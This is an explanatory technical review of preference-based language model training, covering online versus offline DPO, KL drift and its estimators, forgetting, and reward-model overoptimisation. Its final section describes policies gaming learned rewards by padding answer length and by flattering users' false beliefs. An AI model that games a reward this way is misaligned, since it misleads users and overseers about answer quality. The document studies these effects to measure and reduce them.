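Earlier theory mostly treated coverage as a fixed property of the starting model. Kim and colleagues study how it changes during training. They analyse a simple form of online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes both responses in each of n pairs, an oracle picks the winners according to the true preference probabilities, and the DPO loss on that batch determines the next policy. The loss uses the same reference model throughout.

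In Kim and colleagues' analysis, each policy has a list of weights, one for each feature, and r is the distance between its weights and those of the target. They prove that after an update the squared distance is, with high probability, at most a · C(r). C(r) is the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance r of the target, and a is a factor that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Policies closer to the target cover it better, so a successful update makes C(r) smaller. The next batch of the same size then gives a more accurate update, which improves coverage again. They call this the coverage improvement principle.

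To see how quickly the effect can build, we can set C(r) to its upper bound, exp(2r), start at a distance of 3, and choose a batch size that makes a equal to 0.005.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.42 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

If all four batches came from the starting policy instead, C would stay at 403 and the same formula would give a final distance of 0.71. Reaching 0.08 that way would take more than 300 batches. With fresh batches, progress nearly stops in the fourth round because coverage is already good and only the sampling noise of a finite batch remains.

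The principle fails if the batches are too small. With a tenth as many pairs, a would be 0.05 and the bound on the distance after the first round would be about 4.5, which is worse than at the start. The first batch has to contain enough of the rare responses for the policy to learn anything about them, and fresh sampling cannot help with a response that the policy never produces.

### How many comparisons does this save?

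Suppose training may stop once it is within a distance ε of the target, and let C now stand for the coverage constant at the start. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the reference model needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons. On-policy DPO needs about C · ln(1/ε), because each round uses about C comparisons and reduces the distance by a constant factor. If C is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, offline training needs 100,000 comparisons and on-policy training needs about 2,300.

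The short formula for on-policy training omits a term that matters at high precision. The full requirement is the larger of the coverage term and R²/ε², where R is the largest distance that training has to cover. If R is 5, the second term is 2,500 at an ε of 0.1, about the same size as the coverage term. At an ε of 0.01 it is 250,000, while the coverage term is still below 10,000 and offline training needs 10 million comparisons. As ε shrinks further, both requirements grow with 1/ε², so offline training continues to need C/R², or 40, times as many comparisons as on-policy training. Kim and colleagues describe the separation as exponential, which is true of the extra comparisons needed because of poor coverage but not of the total number.

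These figures compare rates of growth and do not predict how many labels a real language model needs. The formulas omit large constants, including one of about 2,800 and another that grows with the number of features. The number of labels needed for offline training also comes from a starting policy chosen to be unfavourable, and an ordinary dataset may be less so.

The proof also depends on several assumptions:

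- **Linear softmax policies.** The log-probability of a response, relative to the reference model, is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a normalising term. Training a real language model changes the features as well as the weights.
- **A reachable target.** Some choice of weights gives exactly the optimal policy, and the target's responses vary in every feature.
- **An exact oracle.** Labels follow Bradley and Terry's model with the true rewards. If the labels come from a flawed judge, the policy converges on the judge's preferences.
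- **Large batches.** Each round needs at least about C new comparisons, times the omitted constants.

Under a somewhat stronger condition on C(r), the batches can vary in size. Kim and colleagues find that it is better to collect many labels at the start, when coverage is poor, and many at the end, when precision matters, with smaller batches in between. They also propose drawing half of the pairs from a fixed distribution, computed before training so that the comparisons are informative about every feature. In theory, this removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but it requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they do not test it experimentally.

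A frozen reward model can directly give the difference between two responses' scores, so the policy does not have to infer it from noisy preference labels. Kim and colleagues prove that the error of a method that fits these differences falls in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for preference labels. The error stops falling when it reaches the reward model's own error, which sampling more responses from the policy cannot reduce.

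### What the coverage experiments measured

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and a fixed reward model with 6.9 billion parameters replaced the oracle. In each of five rounds, the policy wrote two summaries of every post and the reward model picked the better one. Off-policy DPO instead made five passes over the pairs from the first round. On-policy DPO gained clearly more in both reward and GPT-5 mini-judged win rate against the SFT model. Off-policy DPO levelled off early and declined after its first pass.

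The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again with a fixed reward model. The model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 32.0 to 41.3 after three passes of off-policy DPO, and to 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 after successive rounds of on-policy DPO. On-policy DPO moved ahead only in the second round, which fits the principle, since the starting model writes all the responses used in the first. The two methods scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

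REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward, regularises each round toward the previous policy instead of the original reference model. In theory, if every round finds its exact optimum, five rounds have the same effect as multiplying the reward by five, and with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring response. In an experiment that tested this prediction, REBEL's score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, while a corrected version kept improving and reached 44.1. These differences are small, so they support the prediction only weakly.

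The comparisons also don't establish why on-policy training did better. The on-policy arms trained on new labelled pairs in every round while the off-policy arms reused one set, so in the summarization task the on-policy arm had about five times as much labelled data. Part of its lead may come from the extra labels. Kim and colleagues also report win rates and rewards, not coverage, so their results are consistent with the principle but don't show that better coverage caused the improvement.

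### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

The other main explanation is the generation-verification gap, which means that on many tasks checking an answer is simpler than producing one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A model that judges routes only has to learn that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is better than anything else, while a model that produces them has to learn which way to turn in every cell.

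A reward model usually has the same architecture as the policy, so there are as many possible reward models as possible policies, and under standard learning theory both should need the same amount of data. Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward model can need less because large neural networks tend to find simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones.

Fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it also narrows the search, because this two-stage method can return only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO can return any policy that fits the pairs, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting the pairs directly would give the same result as the two-stage method if the search were restricted to the same smaller set of policies. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except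 by learning a reward model first.

Swamy and colleagues argue that the reward DPO defines is as hard to learn as the policy. A policy scores a response one token at a time, and each token's score has to reflect all the ways the text might continue, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the finished response.

A later version of their paper reports that online training led by about 6 points on Reddit summaries, down from 10–12 points in the first version. With 1.4 billion parameters, the policy's win rate against human-written summaries was 49.7% after offline DPO and 56.1% after online DPO from the same SFT model. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rates were 54.9% and 60.8%. The paper also reports how much probability each kind of reward gave to held-out human choices, where guessing would score 0.5. The smaller model's ordinary reward model scored 0.593, and the reward implied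 by DPO scored 0.526. A version of DPO without the reference model scored 0.567. Changing only the reference model and the scaling therefore closed more than half of the gap, so scoring token by token can account for at most the rest.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge one step of this argument. They prove that a policy's implied reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the policy remains almost unable to write a correct answer. The implied reward can separate the two by a margin of δ without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one less than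 once in 40 million attempts.

An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. Finding such a route is thought to be much harder than checking one. After training on correct and incorrect routes, the policy could not write a single correct route, even though its implied reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

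Razin and colleagues attribute the usual weakness of implied rewards to their dependence on exact wording. When training makes one word more likely, its synonyms often become less likely, so the implied reward of a paraphrase can fall even though the meaning is the same. In one test, they trained models to prefer four statements of agreement over four of disagreement. On paraphrases of these statements, ordinary reward models were always right, while implied rewards were right only about 2% of the time. But when models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code, implied rewards were right more often than ordinary ones (72% against 62%).

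A poor implied reward does not show that writing is hard to learn, so the finding weakens one piece of evidence for the generation-verification gap, but it does not refute the explanation. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still explain why DPO and RLHF produce different policies, and suggest DPO's reliance on exact words as another possible cause. That might also fit the result that online training brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, which also depends on exact words.

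### Do these explanations fit the shuffled-data experiment?

Tang and colleagues found that offline training improved little on most datasets when it used the shuffled pairs from an online run. This is hard to explain under either account, because the two runs had the same responses, and therefore the same coverage, and the same labels from a learned judge.

The result does not directly contradict Kim and colleagues, because their main theorem assumes that an exact oracle supplies new labels in each round, whereas a frozen judge supplied all the labels in the shuffled-data experiment. The theorem explains why comparisons on an improved policy's responses are worth collecting, but not how a policy can benefit from new responses when there is no new information from humans.

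The difficulty remains even if we treat the frozen judge as the oracle. In the linear setting, the DPO loss on a given set of pairs has a single minimum, so training that reaches it produces the same policy regardless of the order of the pairs, but the order did matter in the experiment. A neural network trained for a limited number of updates may never reach the minimum, so its final policy can depend on the path training takes, which neither theory models.

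The explanations also suggest different ways to spend a labelling budget. Swamy and colleagues conclude that when judging is simpler than writing, a limited set of human preferences is better used to train a reward model than to train the policy directly. They expect the benefit to be larger on tasks that need long-range planning, and to vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy without a reward model. The coverage theorem is instead a reason to save part of the budget for labelling responses from later policies. Iterated RLHF trains a reward model and also collects labels on these later responses.

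## How far does the model drift from where it started?

Later policies write responses worth labelling because training has moved them away from the SFT model. This movement, called KL drift, also causes problems. A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike the ones people compared, and a policy that has drifted far may have lost abilities it used to have. Whether online training drifts more than offline training depends on whether we compare them per update, for the same improvement, or over a whole training run.

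### Measuring the distance

Nobody can compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, because it is an average over every possible response. Researchers instead sample responses from the policy and check how probable each one is under the policy and under the reference model. A model writes one token at a time, so the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the estimate for one response is

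Σ_t log(π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t))

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. The average over many responses estimates the KL. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the KL for whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token.

KL is summed over the tokens in a response, so it tends to be higher for longer responses. If the policy and the starting model differ by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the KL is 2 nats for summaries of 100 tokens and 20 nats for answers of 1,000 tokens. A policy can raise its KL just by writing more, and KL figures are hard to compare between tasks with different response lengths.

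The direction of the divergence also matters. The RLHF penalty uses the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's responses and is mainly sensitive to responses that have become more common in training. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses and is mainly sensitive to those the policy has stopped giving. Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses half of the time, and training reduces one of them to 0.01%. The reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, because the policy almost never samples the dropped response, while the forward KL is 3.9 nats. If the policy instead gives a response half of the time when the reference model would give it once in a million attempts, the reverse KL is 6.2 nats and the forward KL is 0.69.

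### K1, K3 and where to put them

The log-ratio above is the K1 estimator. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative for a single response although a true KL never is. Many training programs use K3 instead. With r for the ratio π_ref/π at a given token, the two are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r

K3 adds r − 1 to K1. This doesn't change the average, because r averages 1 over tokens sampled from the policy. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. For example, suppose the policy assigns two tokens probabilities of 50% each, and the reference model assigns them 25% and 75%. The K1 values are 0.69 and −0.41, and the K3 values are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14, the true KL.

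Either estimator is fine for measuring drift, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that problems can arise when training uses them as a penalty. Training can subtract the estimate from the reward, which REINFORCE does not differentiate, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often the policy gives that response. Each placement accounts for only one of these effects, and only K1 in the reward gives the right gradient on its own.

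In the two-token example, the true KL rises by 0.27 for each unit increase in the log-odds of the first token, so a correct penalty pulls the policy back with that strength.

| Placement | Pull in the example | What it amounts to | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.27 | The intended penalty | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No penalty, only added noise | Often unstable |
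| K3 in the reward | 0.02 | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.25 | A forward KL penalty at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no average effect because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero, which is also why a baseline has no average effect. K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a token 1% of the time and the reference model gives it 50%. K1 is −3.9, so subtracting it from the reward gives the policy a bonus whenever it samples the token, whereas K3 is 45, so subtracting it imposes a large penalty and makes the token even less likely.

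Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using values of β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value. With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at all but one value. Of the two stable placements, K1 in the reward gave the better models. At a β of 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

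GRPO commonly uses the K3 estimator in the loss. Its "KL penalty" therefore mostly discourages the policy from assigning very low probability to tokens that the reference model would use, and the same β in two papers may scale different penalties.

### How much reward does each nat buy?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of RLHF at Anthropic. The team trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against reward models fitted to people's choices. For much of training, reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Under that relationship, the first nat of KL adds as much reward as the next three, or the five after those.

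The lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel when all the policies used the same reward model. Bai and colleagues suggested that developers might therefore train a small model and use its line, together with a large model's starting score, to predict the large model's reward after training.

Their explanation is that small changes in a policy produce very little KL. Take two equally likely responses with rewards 1 and 0, and move a share δ of the probability to the better one. The average reward rises by δ, and the KL is about 2δ². Moving 0.1 gives a KL of 0.02 nats and moving 0.2 gives 0.08, so doubling the gain roughly quadruples the KL. The same holds for a neural network. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the approximation KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where δ is now the change in the parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's output is to such changes.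 The reward changes in proportion to δ, because the initial model has not yet been optimised for it.

Bai and colleagues inferred that most of RLHF training stays within the range where this approximation works. The straight line is weak evidence for that, because the same relation can hold even when the policy changes a lot. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the optimal policy for any β gains exactly s√(2 KL). At 8 nats, its average reward is four standard deviations above the reference model's, a level the reference model would reach about once in 30,000 responses. No policy can gain more reward for the same KL in this case, which fits Bai and colleagues' guess that the line may be an upper bound.

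The reward in these plots is the learned score, which can keep rising after the responses have stopped improving. Later work uses the same kind of plot to compare algorithms. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary PPO with Dual-PPO, using policies trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data with a learned reward. Dual-PPO keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the initial policy and adds one for moving away from the current policy. It earned more reward than ordinary PPO at the same KL, and the gap widened as the KL increased.

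Dual-PPO's final reward was 9.52, against 9.07 for PPO. A larger model acting as judge preferred Dual-PPO's responses to the initial model's 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for PPO. These final scores have no matching KL figures, so the curves are better evidence that Dual-PPO gains more reward for the same drift.

Brown and colleagues compared PPO with their own method, KLQ, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, again with learned rewards. The two methods' curves of reward against KL nearly overlapped, and both had bumps that probably reflect chance variation between runs. Yet GPT-4o mini preferred KLQ's responses at every penalty strength tested. This preference is uncertain because there were only 32 prompts per dataset, but two policies with the same reward and KL can produce different responses.

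### Does online or offline training drift more?

Drift per step is the KL between the policy before and after one update. Drift per unit of gain is the KL from the starting model needed for a given improvement. Total drift is the KL from the starting model when training ends.

A policy can score low on one of these measures and high on another. Suppose each update moves the policy by 0.001 nats. Under the quadratic approximation, KL grows with the square of the distance moved, so 100 updates in unrelated directions give a total of about 0.1 nats, while 100 updates in the same direction give about 10 nats. Small updates can therefore move a policy far from where it started if the reward keeps favoring the same direction.

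The evidence suggests that training on fresh responses causes less drift for the same gain. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO, which trains on fresh responses, or SFT on fixed correct answers. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning the new task and keeping older abilities. GRPO improved on the new tasks while its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing much more on the unrelated benchmarks.

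Unlike SFT, GRPO trains on fresh responses and learns from incorrect ones, so Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences on the science task.

| Method | Source of the responses | Learns from incorrect responses? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current policy | Yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current policy | No |
| SimPO | Fixed dataset | Yes |
| SFT | Fixed dataset | No |

At the same accuracy, the two methods that used the current policy's responses had a much smaller KL than the two that used fixed data. Learning from incorrect responses made little difference. This is not quite a test of DPO, because SimPO's loss has no reference model and so doesn't include a measure of distance from the starting model.

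A small example shows why training on fresh responses helps limit drift. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer A 60% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer 30% of the time. Keeping only the correct samples and rescaling gives A about 86% and B about 14%, at a KL of 0.36 nats. SFT on a fixed dataset containing only B also leads to perfect accuracy, but at a KL of 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling gives the closest policy with perfect accuracy, and that under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. The convergence proof treats training as repeatedly selecting correct responses and fitting the policy to them, but ordinary gradient steps on a neural network need not follow that path exactly.

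The age of the responses also matters within online training. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and no KL penalty. One version used each batch of responses for a single update. The other split each batch in two, so its second update used slightly old responses. The single-update version, which was exactly on-policy, stayed significantly closer to the initial model and solved more problems at the first attempt, for example 55.4% against 53.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The two-update version also had a small bonus for varied output, so the age of the responses was not the only difference.

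All three of these comparisons used tasks with checkable answers. The closest evidence for learned human preferences comes from Tang and colleagues, whose online policies generally had higher win rates than their offline policies at equal KL. Their results agree with the three comparisons, although a learned reward can also lead a policy towards responses that are neither good nor close to the starting model's.

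Neither online nor offline training generally drifts less in total, because developers largely set the drift through the KL penalty, the learning rate and the length of training. A policy that has learned little will also have a low KL, so a low KL is hard to interpret without knowing how much the policy improved.

Drift per step depends mainly on the update rule. PPO and GRPO have a built-in limit on the update from each batch. DPO's loss refers to the starting model but does not limit any single update, so the learning rate has to keep updates small. A sudden jump in drift per step can be an early sign of collapse.

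### Is drift what causes forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues go further and argue that the KL on the new task determines how much a model forgets, whatever the training method. Their best-known result comes from a toy experiment. They trained a small network to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone, counting any digit of the right parity as correct. A quadratic curve in the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL explained 93%, and measures of how far the weights moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, forward KL explained 71%.

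They also tested the idea in the toy task by calculating which correct labels required the smallest KL and using those for SFT. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The model's final distribution therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it.

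In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) agree that fresh responses reduce forgetting but doubt that KL from the starting model explains it. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, using automatic checks instead of a learned preference reward. On the general knowledge task, SFT on a larger model's answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following.

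In their explanation, SFT minimises the forward KL from the optimal policy to the model, while reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL from the model to the optimal policy. Both divergences measure the model's distance from this target, not from the starting model. Forward KL forces the model to cover everything the target does, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on one part of the target. Concentrating in this way might seem more likely to destroy old knowledge.

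Chen and colleagues checked this with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, reverse KL forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had two bell curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other almost intact, while forward KL took probability from the old curve to cover the new task and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The researchers think a language model is more like the second case, since it already has many kinds of behaviour. Reverse KL protected the old knowledge less when the new task was further from anything the model already did.

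They also tested how well KL predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was only 0.52. GRPO had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting, but among the other methods, a higher KL did not always come with more forgetting. For example, after training on general knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points when it learned from its own initial responses. When it learned from a larger model's responses, its KL was higher, at 48.4, but it lost fewer points, at 28.9.

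The correlation of 0.52 is not directly comparable with the R² of 0.96 or 0.71. It pools tasks with very different KL scales, from under 10 nats in some general knowledge runs to more than 1,200 in one arithmetic run, and response length may account for some of that range. It also assumes a linear relationship, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve. Pooling cannot explain the reversed order within a single task, but noise might, since each KL estimate used only 100 examples. KL from the starting model looks like a useful warning sign for forgetting, but not a complete explanation of it.

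Chen and colleagues found that SFT on correct responses that the model generated at the start of each epoch caused little or no forgetting, while SFT on responses from only the initial model caused a lot. As with semi-online DPO, slightly old responses seem to be good enough.

### Fixed and moving anchors

The kind of drift that the KL penalty limits depends on the anchor, the model the policy is compared with. If the anchor is always the SFT model, the penalty limits total drift. As long as the objective is higher than at the start, the KL from the SFT model cannot exceed the gain in reward divided by β. For example, if β is 0.1 and the reward has risen by 2, the KL is at most 20 nats.

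An anchor that follows the policy does not limit how far the policy can drift from its starting point. *EMA Policy Gradient* uses an exponential moving average of the policy's parameters as the anchor. At each step, the anchor becomes η times its old value plus 1 − η times the policy's current value. If η is 0.99 and the policy moves steadily, the anchor stays about 99 steps behind, so the penalty depends on how fast the policy is moving rather than on its total drift.

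He and colleagues combine the two kinds of anchor. They give a weight of α to the KL from the initial model π_0 and 1 − α to the KL from the current policy π_t, and prove that this equals a single penalty with an anchor proportional to

π_0^α · π_t^(1−α)

The table compares total drift under three anchors, assuming that the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that β is 1, and that each training round reaches its exact optimum.

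| Anchor | KL from the start after round 1 | After round 5 | After round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mixture with α = 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 21.2 | 50 |
| Previous round's policy | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 | None |

When the anchor is the previous round's policy, the policy drifts only 0.5 nats from one round to the next, but after ten rounds it is 50 nats from the start. In this idealised setting, the mixture eventually stops at the same policy as a fixed anchor with a tenth of the penalty, and the second anchor only makes the approach more gradual. Dual-PPO's better curve must then come from easier optimisation along the way.

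He and colleagues argue that a moving anchor helps because PPO otherwise limits the policy to responses close to both the initial model and the current policy, and this region shrinks as the two move apart. Some developers get a similar effect by occasionally resetting the reference model to the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that these resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty. Letting the policy drift further from the initial model is less risky when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.

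*Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) uses separate penalties for drift from the base model and drift from the previous policy. The first penalty has a fixed strength. The second doubles in strength when the last update moved the policy at least 1.5 times a chosen target distance, and halves when it moved the policy at most two-thirds of that distance.

Training a new policy in each round of labelling, instead of continuing with the old one, is another way to keep drift from adding up. Bai and colleagues did this in their iterated training.

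## When does a rising reward stop meaning better answers?

If a policy drifts far enough, its learned reward can keep rising while its answers get worse. This overoptimisation happens both in online training with a fixed reward model and in offline preference training, but for different reasons.

### Measuring the turning point

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, because collecting enough human judgements to grade every stage of training would have been too expensive. They used the gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and used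 the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

They did this with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n samples n responses to each prompt from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This selection also changes the distribution of responses. The KL of the new distribution from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

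With d for the square root of the KL, two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β vary with the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

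| Method | α | β | KL at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | KL at which the whole gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.0 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| RL | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 | 403 |
| RL with a better proxy | 0.6 | 0.15 | 403 | 3.01 | 2,981 |

The gold reward's peak under RL is very sensitive to β. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while α for RL hardly changed, so they allow much more training before the gold reward falls. The RL formula cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to 60,000.

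RL improved less and overoptimised less than best-of-n at the same KL. Some changes to a policy raise its KL without affecting the reward, so KL is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, which suggests the larger policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes over the same data did not. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons.

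One argument for scaling the KL budget with the number of comparisons is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M responses averages at most σ√(2 log 2M) above the mean, and the comparisons give no information about any other response. A KL budget of K nats separately limits the gain to σ√(2K), so K should grow roughly in proportion to log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would then justify about twice the KL budget and raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

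In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward, though a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training policies. They used 8,192 samples per prompt, which limited best-of-n to a KL of about 8 nats.

### What online training exploits

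Random errors in the proxy would not by themselves make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above the mean on the gold reward, because half of their lead comes from noise. The improvement is smaller than the proxy score indicates, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

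Gao and colleagues therefore blame the fall mainly on errors that appear as the policy moves away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy may reward length without limit. When the policy produces longer answers, the proxy scores them highly and training makes them more common. The proxy gets no new labels, so it isn't corrected when the extra length stops helping.

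Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it does no harm because it still ranks every response correctly. Khalaf and colleagues analyzed selection methods and found that the true reward could also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

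Giving longer answers is one of the best-measured ways to exploit a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three kinds of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences about conversations (RLCD).

| Data | Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | Share of reward gain not explained by length | Win rate over SFT with the learned reward | Win rate over SFT with a length-only reward |
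|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

"A Long Way to Go" separated length from other improvements by comparing responses within bands of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, responses of similar length scored hardly any higher after training. The paper then replaced the reward model with a formula that only rewards a response for being close to a target length. The resulting policies beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained with the reward model did, though the judges were language models, which may favour long answers themselves.

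On WebGPT, the reward model learned little beyond response length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference pairs so that the longer response won about as often as it lost, the model's accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Flattery starts with an error in the human preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a finding by Sharma and colleagues that annotators are more likely to prefer responses that match a user's views. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward agreement itself. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes this worse.

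When a user holds a false belief, the policy that exactly solves the RLHF objective agrees with it more often than the reference model does if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among agreeing responses than among correcting ones. When β is small, the highest rewards get far more weight in this average.

For example, let the reference model agree with the user 30% of the time, and let every correction have a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, and the rest are charming enough to get 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, so with β at 5 the policy agrees slightly less often than the reference model, 29.6% of the time. With β at 1 it agrees 43% of the time, and with β at 0.5, 87%. A developer who tested only the lightly optimised policy, with β at 5, would conclude that training reduces flattery.

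Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop flattery from increasing. The gold-reward method could miss this exploit if the gold model had learned from the same annotators, because its score would rise along with the proxy's.

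### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. SLiC is a loss that stops pushing two responses apart once the gap between them is wide enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

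For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. The RL formula from the gold-reward experiments fitted these curves well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. When the penalty was weak, most runs did best after training on a quarter of the dataset and then got worse, so repeated passes over the same pairs cannot be the cause. IPO overoptimised less than the other two losses. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately.

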